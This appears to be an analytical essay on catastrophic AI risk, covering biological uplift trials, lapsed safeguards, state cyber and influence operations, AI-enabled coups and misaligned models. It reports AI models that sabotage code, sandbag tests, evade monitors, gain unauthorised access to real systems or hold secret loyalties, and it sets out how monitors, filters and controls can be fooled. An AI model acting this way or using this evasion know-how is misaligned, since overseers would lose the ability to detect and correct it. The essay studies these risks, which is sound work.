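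Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found another cause in the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. In one task, participants had to choose materials and a method on a computer before doing any hands-on work. The original analysis counted 56 AI users as choosing correctly, but only 12 of them (21%) went on to succeed, which made the hands-on work look like the obstacle. However, many of the 56 had ordered several options, of which only some were right, and later used the wrong ones. Only 29 had both the right materials and the right method at their last attempt. If the 12 successes came from those 29, the success rate at the hands-on stage was 41%.

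Much of the failure therefore came before the work required manual skill, at a stage where the models often gave wrong advice. The 41% may overstate how well novices in general would do, since those who chose correctly may also have been the more careful workers. But the two explanations lead to very different forecasts, because a lack of tacit knowledge might remain an obstacle for many years, while wrong advice tends to disappear as models improve. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes they found and handle badly worded questions better. They think a new trial could well find a larger effect.

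Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of comparable size on models from the second half of 2026. Newer tests mostly measure models working alone. In September, *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents the records of 20 real decisions in drug discovery and genomics and asked what the laboratory should do next. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41% of the criteria, which were based on the scientists' actual decisions. The agents interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. One-sentence hints showed that they often had the necessary knowledge. An experienced scientist could supply such a hint, but a novice usually couldn't, so models with this weakness may help experts more than beginners.

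Developers have also become less willing to vouch for their models. *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (WDBO, 2026), an Associated Press story, reports that Anthropic said in September 2026 that its 2025 models had been well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research. For current models, Anthropic said, "the evidence is no longer certain, and we cannot make that same assurance". This means that results from mid-2025 are a poor guide to the models people use now. The statement concerns sophisticated users, so it doesn't show that beginners have become dangerous.

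The evidence is missing partly because developers have little incentive to produce it. Anthropic runs its expensive human trials only on models behind the frontier, to find out whether they need the stronger safeguards. Its best models get those safeguards automatically, so a trial would not change that decision. This is sensible for a safety programme, but it leaves forecasters without data from human trials on the models that matter most.

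### From a trial to an attack

Even a perfect trial couldn't establish that people who succeed in the laboratory could carry out a real attack. Anthropic gives three reasons for its uncertainty: it doesn't know who the attackers would be or how skilled they are, experts disagree about how much tacit knowledge matters, and it has to test harmless tasks instead of the dangerous ones.

Hong and colleagues' participants were paid volunteers who agreed to turn up five days a week. A real attacker might be more driven, or might be too disorganised to keep a culture alive over a weekend. Active Site supplied a working laboratory and every material, and participants did not have to combine the separate stand-in tasks into one project or hide what they were doing, which made the trial easier than a real attack. But participants also had only eight weeks, could not study at home and could not ask another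 person for help, limits an attacker would not face. Nobody knows which set of differences matters more.

Righetti tries to bridge this gap with explicit assumptions. He multiplies six factors: the number of people with the education and money, the share who could do the laboratory work, the share who would also manage the practical side without being stopped, the share of those who would try in a given year, the probability that a release grows into an epidemic, and the number of deaths if it does. He defines an epidemic as an outbreak that kills more than 10,000 people within three years. Where he lacked direct data, he used past terrorist plots, comparisons with other activities, interviews and expert surveys.

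He then asked what would happen if AI passed two tests. In the first, a controlled trial, AI would enable an extra 10% of people with science degrees to complete a demanding virology procedure. In the second, an expert panel would judge attack plans written with AI to be satisfactory. His central estimates for the factors that change are below.

| Group | People | Could do the laboratory work, without AI → with AI | Would try each year, per million able |
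|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorate in laboratory biology | 150,000 | 20% → 40% | 0.3 → 0.3 |
| Bachelor's degree in science or engineering | 20 million | 1% → 11% | 0.03 → 0.06 |
| Others | 200 million | 0.1% → 1% | 0.01 → 0.02 |

With these inputs, the yearly probability of an epidemic caused by a lone wolf rises from 0.15% to about 1.0%. The risk from people with doctorates doubles, while the risk from people with bachelor's degrees rises 22-fold and the risk from everyone else rises 20-fold. Since the total rises only about sevenfold, people with doctorates must account for roughly three quarters of the risk without AI. With AI, they account for about a fifth, and most of the risk would come from people whom the security services have had little reason to think about.

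That result depends partly on Righetti's assumption that people without doctorates would become twice as likely to try, which no laboratory trial can check. If their motivation stayed the same, their contribution would rise only 10- or 11-fold, and the total would rise about fourfold.

Righetti's 90% interval for the risk with AI is very wide, from 0.15% to 13% a year. He estimates 2,000 deaths a year without AI and 14,000 with it, and the interval for the second figure is also very wide, from 1,200 to 305,000. Both death figures are medians from a simulation. Multiplying his central estimates for the probability and the death toll gives about 26,000 deaths a year with AI. Expected harm is a mean, which is higher than the median in a distribution this skewed, so using the 14,000 in a comparison will understate the risk.

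Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments) reviewed the model and gave their own estimates. Their medians were 0.1% without AI and 0.6% with it. They had seen Righetti's analysis, so the agreement is weaker evidence than if they had worked independently.

A larger survey produced similar estimates. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters about the yearly risk, as of 2028, of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. According to *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025), the median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI reached several hypothetical abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. The question is broader than Righetti's because it isn't limited to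 lone attackers, but it also requires ten times as many deaths. Despite these differences, both sources estimate that AI would multiply a small risk by between five and seven.

The Forecasting Research Institute later asked forecasters how the result of a laboratory trial should change such estimates. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that they thought the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would only double if a repeat of the Active Site trial found a fivefold improvement. That is about what the arithmetic gives if novices account for a quarter of the initial risk and only their share grows fivefold (0.75 + 5 × 0.25 = 2). Multiplying a whole risk estimate by a trial result for novices would be a mistake, because part of the risk comes from people the trial did not test.

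### How safeguards help, and how they lapse

All of these estimates assume that attackers can get the model's help, which safeguards make less likely. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and add classifiers, separate AI systems that read the conversation as it happens and block harmful parts. They also vet customers who need unfiltered access for legitimate research. Anthropic pays outsiders up to $45,000 for a new "universal jailbreak", a way around the classifiers that works across a whole dangerous topic. It says more than 100 people take part each month.

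Such measures work best against people with little skill, who need help with almost everything. Anthropic expects a non-expert to need dozens of answers over weeks or months. If each of 50 requests independently had a 90% chance of getting past the filter, the chance of all 50 getting through would be about 0.5%. This calculation doesn't hold for someone with a universal jailbreak, who can use it for every request. Small actors also have few ways around the filter, since they can't train a leading model and few could steal one. But filters on one company's model help only while no comparable model has published weights.

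Refusals don't stop all misuse. The novices in Zhang and colleagues' study reached expert-level scores despite the models' existing safeguards. Many of the facts that help an attacker also help a medical student, so a filter that blocked all of them would make the model useless for biology.

Safeguards can also fail because they are switched off. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its biological classifiers had not run on any traffic through the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the gap lasted eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026, and covered about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had turned off blocking and logging, so nobody who might have noticed a problem saw the traffic. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors,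 and many did no screening that could have stopped even a low-skilled attacker. Anthropic thinks a malicious person could probably have been hired before April 2026.

Anthropic then used another of its models to search every message people sent during the period. The search flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from the company's own teams, 378 came from exercises in which contractors deliberately tried to make the model misbehave, and 62 came from elsewhere. Staff read those 62 and a random sample of 30 conversations from the exercises. They found no clearly concerning misuse, only a handful of conversations on subjects with both peaceful and harmful uses.

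The clean result is reassuring about what happened but is weak evidence of how dangerous the gap was. At the highest rate in Righetti's table, 0.3 attempts a year per million capable people, a group of 50,000 would make 0.015 attempts a year even if every member had the skill. So Anthropic would almost certainly have found nothing, whether the gap was harmless or would have let the first determined attacker through. The greater danger was that someone might learn of the gap and apply for a job because of it, which a count of past conversations can't measure.

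The gap also affected Anthropic's own risk estimate. In February 2026, while the filters were still off, the company rated its contribution to this risk "very low but not negligible", in a report that discussed the classifiers at length but did not consider the contractor platforms. In August it corrected the February rating to "low" and said the discovery made it more likely that other such gaps existed. Its bounty programme had measured how hard it was to get past the filter, but attackers could also have used an unfiltered route. An estimate of the probability of access has to include both routes, and small actors could easily be more likely to gain access through the unfiltered one.

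## States and other well-resourced actors

The safeguards that restrain small actors are much less effective against states, state-backed teams and large companies. These actors employ experts who can often supply an answer that a filter withholds. Some can also avoid the filtered product by training a leading model themselves, and others by stealing or copying one. WDBO reports that in September 2026 Anthropic described an "industrial-scale, covert campaign" to extract a model's abilities and reproduce them in another. Such a copy might not have the original's safeguards. An actor with stolen weights may even be able to undo precautions the developer took during training. Anthropic removed some material from the training data of Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model in February 2026, to make the model less dangerous. But it thought a sophisticated group with the weights could plausibly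 reverse this by training the model further.

Well-resourced actors can also keep working for years, whereas most people planning a biological attack alone would soon give up. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then ran a secret programme for well over a decade, with a staff of tens of thousands.

On the other hand, these actors have more to lose. A government has cities, armies and trade that other governments can attack or cut off, and its leaders usually want to stay alive and in office. A contagious weapon would probably also infect the attacker's own population. Aum Shinrikyo, which wanted the world to end, had no such reasons for restraint. But deterrence works only if the victim can identify the attacker, and it does little to prevent accidents. In 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60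 people.

The risk from a state therefore depends heavily on whether its government would attempt an attack at all.

### Weapons programmes

Anthropic's main worry about small actors is that they might reproduce known weapons. Its separate threat model for better-resourced groups is that a team with expert backing creates a novel chemical or biological weapon far more damaging than COVID-19. AI would act as something like a team of world-class experts, suggesting hypotheses and improving designs. Anthropic has moderately well-resourced programmes in mind, and cites a US State Department report as credible evidence that secret weapons programmes exist despite the treaties.

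For the catastrophe to happen, someone would have to seriously try to make the weapon in breach of international agreements, succeed, and then release it, on purpose or by accident. Anthropic considers each step plausible but the whole sequence highly unlikely.

"Highly unlikely" covers a wide range. If each of the three steps had a one-in-ten chance in a given decade, the sequence would have a 1 in 1,000 chance, and if the weapon killed 100 million people, the expected harm would be 10,000 deaths a year. If each step had a one-in-four chance, which is still unlikely, the sequence would have a 1 in 64 chance and the expected harm would be about 156,000 deaths a year. Righetti's central estimates for lone wolves with AI imply about 26,000 deaths a year. The states' total could be well below that or six times as high, because two reasonable analysts could easily disagree about whether each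 step has a one-in-ten or a one-in-four chance.

AI would mainly change the middle step, though better odds of success could also encourage attempts. A government that has built a weapon can lose control of it without deciding to use it.

In February 2026 Anthropic rated this risk as low, "but with substantial uncertainty", which was higher than its rating for known weapons at the time. It relied on the limits of the model's abilities because it had aimed its filters at known weapons, not novel ones. It is uncertain how much AI helps people who are already experts, and Anthropic had not yet worked out which kinds of help would matter most. By September it could no longer give the same assurance about its newer models.

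Filters for this threat are hard to design because dangerous requests can look like ordinary science. According to WDBO, Anthropic's systems blocked a request for help with a grant application for research on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus. The project would have altered how easily the virus spreads and how well it evades the immune system. Anthropic said such work could lead to better vaccines and treatments but could also make the virus more dangerous. In February the company doubted that it could reduce the risk to a very low level without doing more harm than good to medical research. It has since restricted a wide range of biology questions on newer models such as Claude Fable 5.

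If AI systems can give significant help with novel weapons, Anthropic recommends that developers also protect the weights well enough that even well-staffed groups would be unlikely to cause a catastrophe by stealing them. It thinks this would probably require about Security Level 4 on RAND's scale, a standard meant to withstand most operations by OC4 attackers.

### Cyber and influence operations

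States have already used commercial AI models in operations against other countries. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes one that the company stopped. According to a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, Anthropic attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The operators persuaded Claude that it was working for a cybersecurity firm on defensive tests. Claude then carried out 80 to 90% of the operation by itself, against about 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

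In *AI-orchestrated cyberespionage campaign*, Piscitello lists the tasks the operators gave Claude, from finding weaknesses to harvesting passwords and extracting data. He also quotes Anthropic's claim that the campaign was the first documented case of an AI agent gaining access to confirmed high-value targets to collect intelligence.

The campaign's purpose was spying, and nobody has reported deaths or physical damage, so it was far from a catastrophe. However, an intruder who can move through a chemical manufacturer's network to copy files has done some of the work needed to disrupt its operations. The rest would be harder, because companies often keep the systems that run a plant separate from office computers, and the intruder would need to understand the plant. The campaign is therefore better evidence of what states can do with AI than of what they are willing to do.

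Influence operations have reached more people. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* described a Russian and an Iranian campaign that used ChatGPT. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI rated the Russian campaign 5 and the Iranian campaign 4 on a 1-to-6 impact scale. Few earlier campaigns had scored above 2.

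The Russian operators ran a front organisation called the Social Research Center, with an invented leader named Mia Clark. They hired staff in Latin America who apparently did not know whom they were working for. The campaign mainly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation, and circulated fake audio of the Ukrainian consul in Ecuador insulting Ecuadorians. During protests in Bolivia in May 2026, it released another fake recording, in which an employee of the state water company claimed that the government was about to declare an emergency and cut off water to La Paz. The Bolivian government denied the claim.

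The Iranian operators posed as seven journalists and pitched articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 of these articles. One outlet had nearly two million Facebook followers, but the operators' social media comments got few likes or replies.

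A rumour about water during a protest could have led to violence, but the observed effects were fact-checks, denials and misleading articles. OpenAI thought both campaigns "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier, so their counterfactual impact may be smaller than their scores suggest. It is also uncertain whether they were state operations, because OpenAI did not attribute the Russian campaign to any government agency and thought the Iranian one looked like the work of a commercial group for hire.

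OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* describes accounts, probably from China, that generated comments blaming AI data centres for higher electricity bills. Paganini (2026) reports in *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation* that a Russian group published a fake index of countries' "sovereignty". Such propaganda would probably contribute to a catastrophe only indirectly, for instance by worsening a crisis that ends in war.

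All these cases were discovered because the operators used an American company's product, and the company could read what they typed. A state that runs its own model, or a stolen one, leaves no such record for a company to read. The known cases may therefore underrepresent the most capable actors and the operations they most wanted to hide.

### War

AI could make war more likely even if nobody uses it for that purpose, as in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's example of better missile tracking. A shift in the balance of power could have a similar effect, and Anthropic warns that AI systems able to automate research could disrupt that balance between and within nations. A government that expects its rival to become unbeatable in two years has a reason to attack while it still can. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* adds that such high stakes might make powerful actors more willing to take risks.

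The same competition could push armies to deploy autonomous weapons before testing them properly. In a crisis, the weapons might act faster than commanders could intervene. They could also make it easier at home for a government to go to war, because it would have fewer soldiers to recruit and fewer bereaved families to answer to.

AI might also prevent wars. Many begin because at least one side misjudges its chances, and better analysis could correct that if leaders believed it. AI could also help inspectors check that countries were keeping to a treaty. It isn't obvious which effects would be larger.

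Even a small effect of AI on the risk of war would matter, because war already accounts for so much expected harm. As an invented example, suppose the chance of a nuclear war that kills 100 million people is 0.5% a year, which comes to 500,000 expected deaths a year. If AI raised or lowered that chance by a tenth, to 0.55% or 0.45%, it would add or prevent 50,000 expected deaths a year, nearly twice Righetti's figure for lone wolves with AI.

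Most of this harm would count as structural risk, since nobody would be using AI to start the war. A comparison of only misuse and misalignment could therefore leave out what might be AI's largest effect on the risk from states.

### How AI could help a small group seize power

In an AI-enabled human takeover, a person or small group uses AI to gain lasting, unaccountable control over a state or the world. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued for taking this risk seriously in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought. Davidson defended their argument at length in a podcast interview, *46 - Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (Filan, 2025).

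Their argument starts from how coups work without AI. Davidson draws on *Seizing Power*, in which the political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that soldiers mostly want to avoid bloodshed and end up on the winning side. Plotters therefore try to convince everyone that they have already won. They might capture a radio station and announce that the generals support them. If nobody objects, the generals soon start to support them. A minority of the army can succeed this way even if most soldiers prefer the old government.

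An "executive coup" is slower. An elected leader fills the courts and the legislature with loyalists until nobody can check the leader's power, as Davidson thinks happened in Venezuela.

Both kinds of coup need many people to cooperate, and those people can refuse. Davidson gives the example of military rulers in Ghana who returned power to a more democratic government because so much of society was dissatisfied with them. He thinks the army would be unlikely to help an American president carry out a coup, because soldiers are loyal to the Constitution and expect their colleagues to be too.

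AI could remove this obstacle by doing the work of the people who might refuse, so a leader would no longer need to give helpers a justification they could believe in. The makers of a robot soldier decide whom it obeys, and Davidson thinks current law might allow the government to program one only to obey the commander-in-chief. A leader could also use AI systems that follow instructions to replace officials who would object to mass surveillance.

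Much then depends on whom the systems obey. A system with a singular loyalty serves one person instead of the law or an institution, and a head of state might impose this openly. A system with a secret loyalty appears to behave as intended but works for someone else. If it helps to build later systems, it could pass the loyalty on to them, and they could end up running parts of the government and the army. Davidson thinks it might be enough for 10% of systems to be loyal if the other 90% were designed to do nothing in a constitutional crisis.

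A group could also keep the best AI for itself. If AI systems take over AI research and each generation speeds up work on the next, one developer might pull far ahead of the rest. The people who control its models could then have a large advantage in political strategy, hacking or weapons design. In the most extreme case, they would secretly build an army of drones and so would not need the official army.

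The possible actors include the heads of AI companies as well as presidents and generals. A company's leaders have access to its best models by default, whereas a head of state would have to intervene in their development. But a company would find it harder to turn that access into control of a country. It would have to hide any secret loyalty it built into a model from its own staff, outside testers and anyone who later examined the stored weights with better tools. A general-purpose model also probably wouldn't control military equipment directly, because that would be done by hundreds of specialised systems, which military contractors would be checking for flaws. A president has less to fear from discovery, because they can act in public and claim legal authority at every stage.

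A successful takeover could be very hard to reverse. Strikes and uprisings would lose their force if AI systems did all the work and fighting. 80,000 Hours also points out that a government run by AI could preserve a dictator's aims after the dictator's death. Whether such a takeover would be better or worse than one by misaligned AI is a separate question.

### What might prevent a takeover

If several companies sell AI systems of similar quality, the courts, the opposition and rival states can use them to expose or resist a plot. Davidson agrees that competition would help a great deal, and thinks even two independent developers would provide much of the protection. Each could check the other's models for secret loyalties, and the army could use one company's system to control a robot and give another company's system the power to switch it off.

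However, rivals can't install their own software on robots that the government controls. Competition also helps less if one developer gets far ahead or the government merges all the developers into a single national project. The disagreement is therefore partly about how fast AI will improve once it does most AI research. If progress speeds up only a little, competitors stay close and a takeover becomes much harder.

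Existing law and institutions also offer some protection. 80,000 Hours observes that politicians, voters and the media in democracies will try very hard to keep their power if they can see what is happening, and that nearly everyone would lose from a takeover. Davidson replies that in an executive coup, each step may be legal or at least arguably legal. Courts could rule against the leader, but someone would still have to enforce the ruling.

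One proposed remedy is to train military and government AI to obey the law instead of any individual. Filan objected that the law is often unclear and that breaking it has sometimes been good, as when the United States illegally separated from Britain. Davidson accepted that a rigid rule could prevent too much change. He suggested that in unclear cases the systems could follow their prediction of how Supreme Court judges would rule if they were being reasonable. That would give considerable political power to whoever trained the systems to make those predictions.

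Slow military adoption could also prevent or at least delay a takeover. Armies buy equipment cautiously, and a government whose weapons all need human operators can't use robots to replace soldiers who refuse orders. But a war or an arms race might speed up adoption. A takeover also wouldn't require a fully automated army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions. A group that built its weapons in secret wouldn't depend on the army's buying decisions, although it would need much more capable AI.

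Finally, plotters might not trust their own AI, because a model that can hide its loyalty to a chief executive might also be hiding aims of its own. Filan thought that even a one-in-twenty chance of this should deter someone who already has a comfortable life. Davidson replied that a company already selling the model would have accepted some of this risk, and that making the model loyal to the company's head might not add much. He conceded that plotters would probably have to deploy the model faster than they otherwise would, to keep rival systems out of the army, and that this would increase the danger to them. This distrust is only partly reassuring, because a reckless plotter could go ahead anyway and end up handing power to the AI.

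Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at 10%, without a time limit, but called the number "very made up". He thought some of the conditions were likely, such as a handful of companies controlling the most powerful systems. He thought it less likely that an executive would decide to do something as extreme as planting a secret loyalty in an AI system, or that the plan would work technically. Two such steps at 40% each would give 16%, so reaching 10% takes a further step at about 60%. Davidson noted that he might need to add the chance of a coup by a company to the chance of one by a president. If each had an independent 10% chance, the chance of at least one would be 19%. He also puts the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at about 10%.

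He thinks the risk of an executive coup is greater in China and Russia, whose leaders already hold most of the power they would need. The counterfactual harm might be smaller at first, because one autocracy would replace another, but AI could make the new one far more durable.

### Estimating from past coups, wars and weapons programmes

Historical records can help with some of these estimates. Coups are common enough to count, and successful ones are very rare in mature democracies. But past plotters needed soldiers and officials, and AI might remove that need. Using the old success rate for a coup by robots would assume that the need remains. The record is more useful for estimating how often leaders try to escape limits on their power and how small a force has been enough for a coup to succeed, since AI need not change human ambition or the way people respond to a show of strength.

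Large wars are much rarer than coups. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war in the 81 years since 1945. If the risk had been a constant 3.6% a year, there would still have been about a 5% chance of going 81 years without nuclear use, so the record alone can't rule out a yearly risk as high as 3.6% or as low as 1 in 10,000. The record is even less useful for measuring the effect of AI, because telling a yearly risk of 0.5% from one of 0.55% would take tens of thousands of years of data. Any estimate of how AI changes the risk of nuclear war therefore has to come from studying crises, weapons and decision-making.

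Secrecy makes the risk from state weapons programmes hard to estimate. A state that breaks a treaty hides the attempt, and outsiders may learn of it years later, from a defector or an accident, or never. Historians can count only the programmes that became known and the releases that followed, which gives a rough idea of how often governments that have such weapons use them or lose control of them. No past programme had AI as capable as today's. Anthropic's three-step model therefore has some historical basis for the attempt and the release, but almost none for how much AI would improve the chance of making a weapon worse than any yet seen.

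## Misaligned models

There are some records of coups, wars and weapons programmes to count, but no misaligned model has caused a catastrophe. An estimate of this risk therefore has to start with an argument about what AI systems might do, and then assign probabilities to the steps in that argument.

Copies of a model also share its flaws, so they are more likely to fail together than separate criminals are. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of an agent, each with a 1% chance of doing something destructive in a certain situation. If the chances are independent, about ten copies will misbehave and the other 990 can keep working. But if the 1% is the chance that all the copies share a flaw, there is a 99% chance that none misbehaves and a 1% chance that all 1,000 do so together. The expected number of failures is ten in both cases, but the company could lose control of its whole AI workforce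 only in the second.

A capable model might also hide the evidence an analyst needs. Suppose the analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has harmful aims, and runs a test that would expose 90% of such models. A clean result lowers the chance to about 1%. But if four in five harmful models would recognise the test and behave well, the test would expose only 18% of them, and a clean result would lower the chance only to about 8%.

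### Carlsmith's six premises

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith made the best-known estimate of this risk in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The estimate covers systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion, that can make and carry out plans, and that understand the world well enough to foresee what gaining power would do for them. Money, computing power and staying switched on are useful for almost any aim, so a system with a slightly wrong aim might try to gain resources or avoid being switched off against its developers' wishes.

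Carlsmith broke the path to catastrophe into six premises and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true.

| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| By 2070, building such systems is possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| Building systems that don't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that do but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
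| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The answer was therefore about 5% by 2070. In 2022 Carlsmith raised it to more than 10%.

Modest changes to the inputs can account for a revision of that size. Adding ten percentage points to the probability of each of the first five premises gives 12%, and subtracting ten from each gives 1.8%. Events since 2021 have also made the first two premises look much more likely to be true. Companies now compete to sell agents that plan and act by themselves, and some of those agents excel at hacking. Treating both premises as certain and leaving the other four unchanged would give 9.9%.

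One objection is that multiplying the probabilities of many steps tends to produce a small number whatever the subject. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the "multiple-stage fallacy". His example is the forecaster Nate Silver, who in 2015 listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination, gave Trump about even odds at each, and arrived at a 2% chance. Trump won the nomination. People hesitate to give any step a probability of 95% or more, and they forget that a candidate who clears five hurdles is probably strong enough to clear the sixth.

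The premises also depend on some of the same facts, so multiplying their separate probabilities can give the wrong answer, as it can with linked factors in a misuse estimate. Suppose aligning AI is equally likely to be hard or easy, and each of three steps towards catastrophe has a 90% chance if it is hard and a 10% chance if it is easy. Multiplying the three average chances of 50% gives 12.5%, but the correct answer is 36.5%. Carlsmith's method allows for this in principle, because each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true. In this example, the second step should be given 82% and the third 89%. But someone estimating Carlsmith's fifth premise has to imagine a world in which alignment proved hard and AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage, and could easily judge the premise by today's world instead.

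In a review of the report, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objected to the method and put the total above 77%. Other reviewers put it below 1%.

Long arguments can also lead people to overestimate the risk. People often find a detailed story more convincing than a vague one, although every added detail makes it less probable, so an argument with six plausible premises can seem stronger than it is. A sceptic who thinks one premise is nearly impossible may also give it 5% out of politeness when 0.1% would be closer to their actual view. The calculation is most useful for locating a disagreement, because two people who arrive at 0.5% and 50% can compare their premises and see which ones they disagree about.

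### Anthropic's three kinds of misalignment

Carlsmith estimated the risk from all future systems over about half a century. Anthropic's second risk report of 2026, published in August, gave a much narrower estimate that covered only the company's own models as of 15 July. The most capable were Claude Mythos 5, which only vetted customers can use directly, and an internal model the report calls Model 2.

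The report defines a computation inside a model as misaligned if it could influence what the model does and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the principles Anthropic has set for Claude. A model can therefore count as misaligned for plotting even if it then gives a harmless answer, but not for making an honest mistake.

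The estimate adds up three kinds of misalignment. Known misalignment is what Anthropic already has reason to think exists. Unknown misalignment is either pervasive, meaning it would appear across a broad range of situations, or context-dependent, meaning it would appear in circumstances narrow enough for testers to miss. For each kind, the calculation is:

*Risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it does × share of the harm left unmitigated*

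The report gives its answers in words, and Anthropic argues for each in a numbered claim.

| Kind of misalignment | Probability and harm | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Expected harm is low | Likely |

There are many examples of known misalignment. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes leading models that sabotaged code, assisted fraud and mislabelled data when acting as agents in simulated high-stakes settings. The probability of known misalignment is therefore close to 1, so the claim that its risk is low depends on the harm being small and on people stopping it.

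Anthropic considers eight ways a misaligned model could lead to catastrophe, from quietly underperforming on safety research to escaping the company's control or undermining a government's decisions. It separately judges the risk from deliberately planted misalignment to be low, and leaves it out of the total.

Anthropic rated the combined risk from the three kinds as low, up from very low. Its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 attributes the change to uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote an outside review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They describe it as relatively lightweight and based it solely on the internal version of the report, so they could examine the reasoning but not the underlying evidence. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, but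 it made no redactions.

### Could a model hide its misalignment?

Most of these claims depend on the report's first claim, that models "are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities". A covert capability is a model's ability to deliberately undermine oversight, for instance by planning something without leaving a trace in the reasoning it writes before acting. Anthropic can take much reassurance from the absence of alarming evidence only if models lack such abilities. The report acknowledges that if models have them, many of its other claims would fail too.

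An invented example shows how far this could move the total, with harm in arbitrary units.

| Kind of misalignment | If covert abilities are weak | If covert abilities are strong |
|---|---|---|
| Known | 1 × 100 × 0.1 = 10 | 1 × 100 × 0.1 = 10 |
| Unknown, pervasive | 0.001 × 1,000,000 × 0.5 = 500 | 0.01 × 1,000,000 × 0.9 = 9,000 |
| Unknown, context-dependent | 0.01 × 100,000 × 0.1 = 100 | 0.05 × 100,000 × 0.5 = 2,500 |
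| Total | 610 | 11,510 |

The total rises almost nineteenfold because one mistaken assumption changes four inputs. In both columns, nearly all the risk comes from misalignment that nobody has observed.

Anthropic supports the assumption with tests in which its models struggle to reason without writing the steps down, leave incriminating thoughts out of their reasoning, disguise their actions, and misbehave only on selected occasions. Zvi Mowshowitz, in his commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, thinks the claim is "probably true for now" but doubts the evidence, because a model with strong covert abilities might recognise these tests and do badly on purpose. Anthropic lists the same danger among its own report's limitations.

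Mowshowitz also points out that a model might misbehave only when it is confident nobody is testing it. Anthropic would call this context-dependent misalignment, but the context would cover most of the time the model is in use. He also disagrees that people would be somewhat likely to mitigate pervasive misalignment they did not know about. Such misalignment could exist only if the company were badly wrong about its own models, and the same mistaken beliefs would guide its defences.

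Anthropic's answer is partly that, to cause serious harm, a model would probably have to try, or at least think about trying, many times. If monitoring had an independent 5% chance of catching each attempt, it would have a 99.4% chance of catching at least one of 100. The weak point is the assumption of independence, because a model that could tell which of its actions Anthropic monitors could limit its attempts to the others.

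The monitoring can also miss real problems when no model is trying to evade it. Automated monitors flag suspicious activity, a second stage filters out false alarms, and staff read about 50 of the remaining cases a week. According to Mowshowitz, the filter cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two of Anthropic's tests it also discarded most of the real problems. He thinks this is tolerable if the discarded cases are random, but dangerous if they follow a pattern that a model could learn.

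Mowshowitz's most concrete objection is that Anthropic at first missed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The company found them in July 2026, when it reviewed about 141,000 test transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet. It had begun the review only after similar trouble at OpenAI, so Mowshowitz asks whether it would notice a model that was trying to avoid attention.

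Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth case, from January, which the first search had missed. In all four, the model had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in an outside partner's setup had connected it to real systems. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan selected 9.2 million for Claude to review, and Claude found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. The wider search makes it less likely that many more open break-ins remain undiscovered. It provides little evidence about concealed ones, and Anthropic used its own model to look for its models' misconduct.

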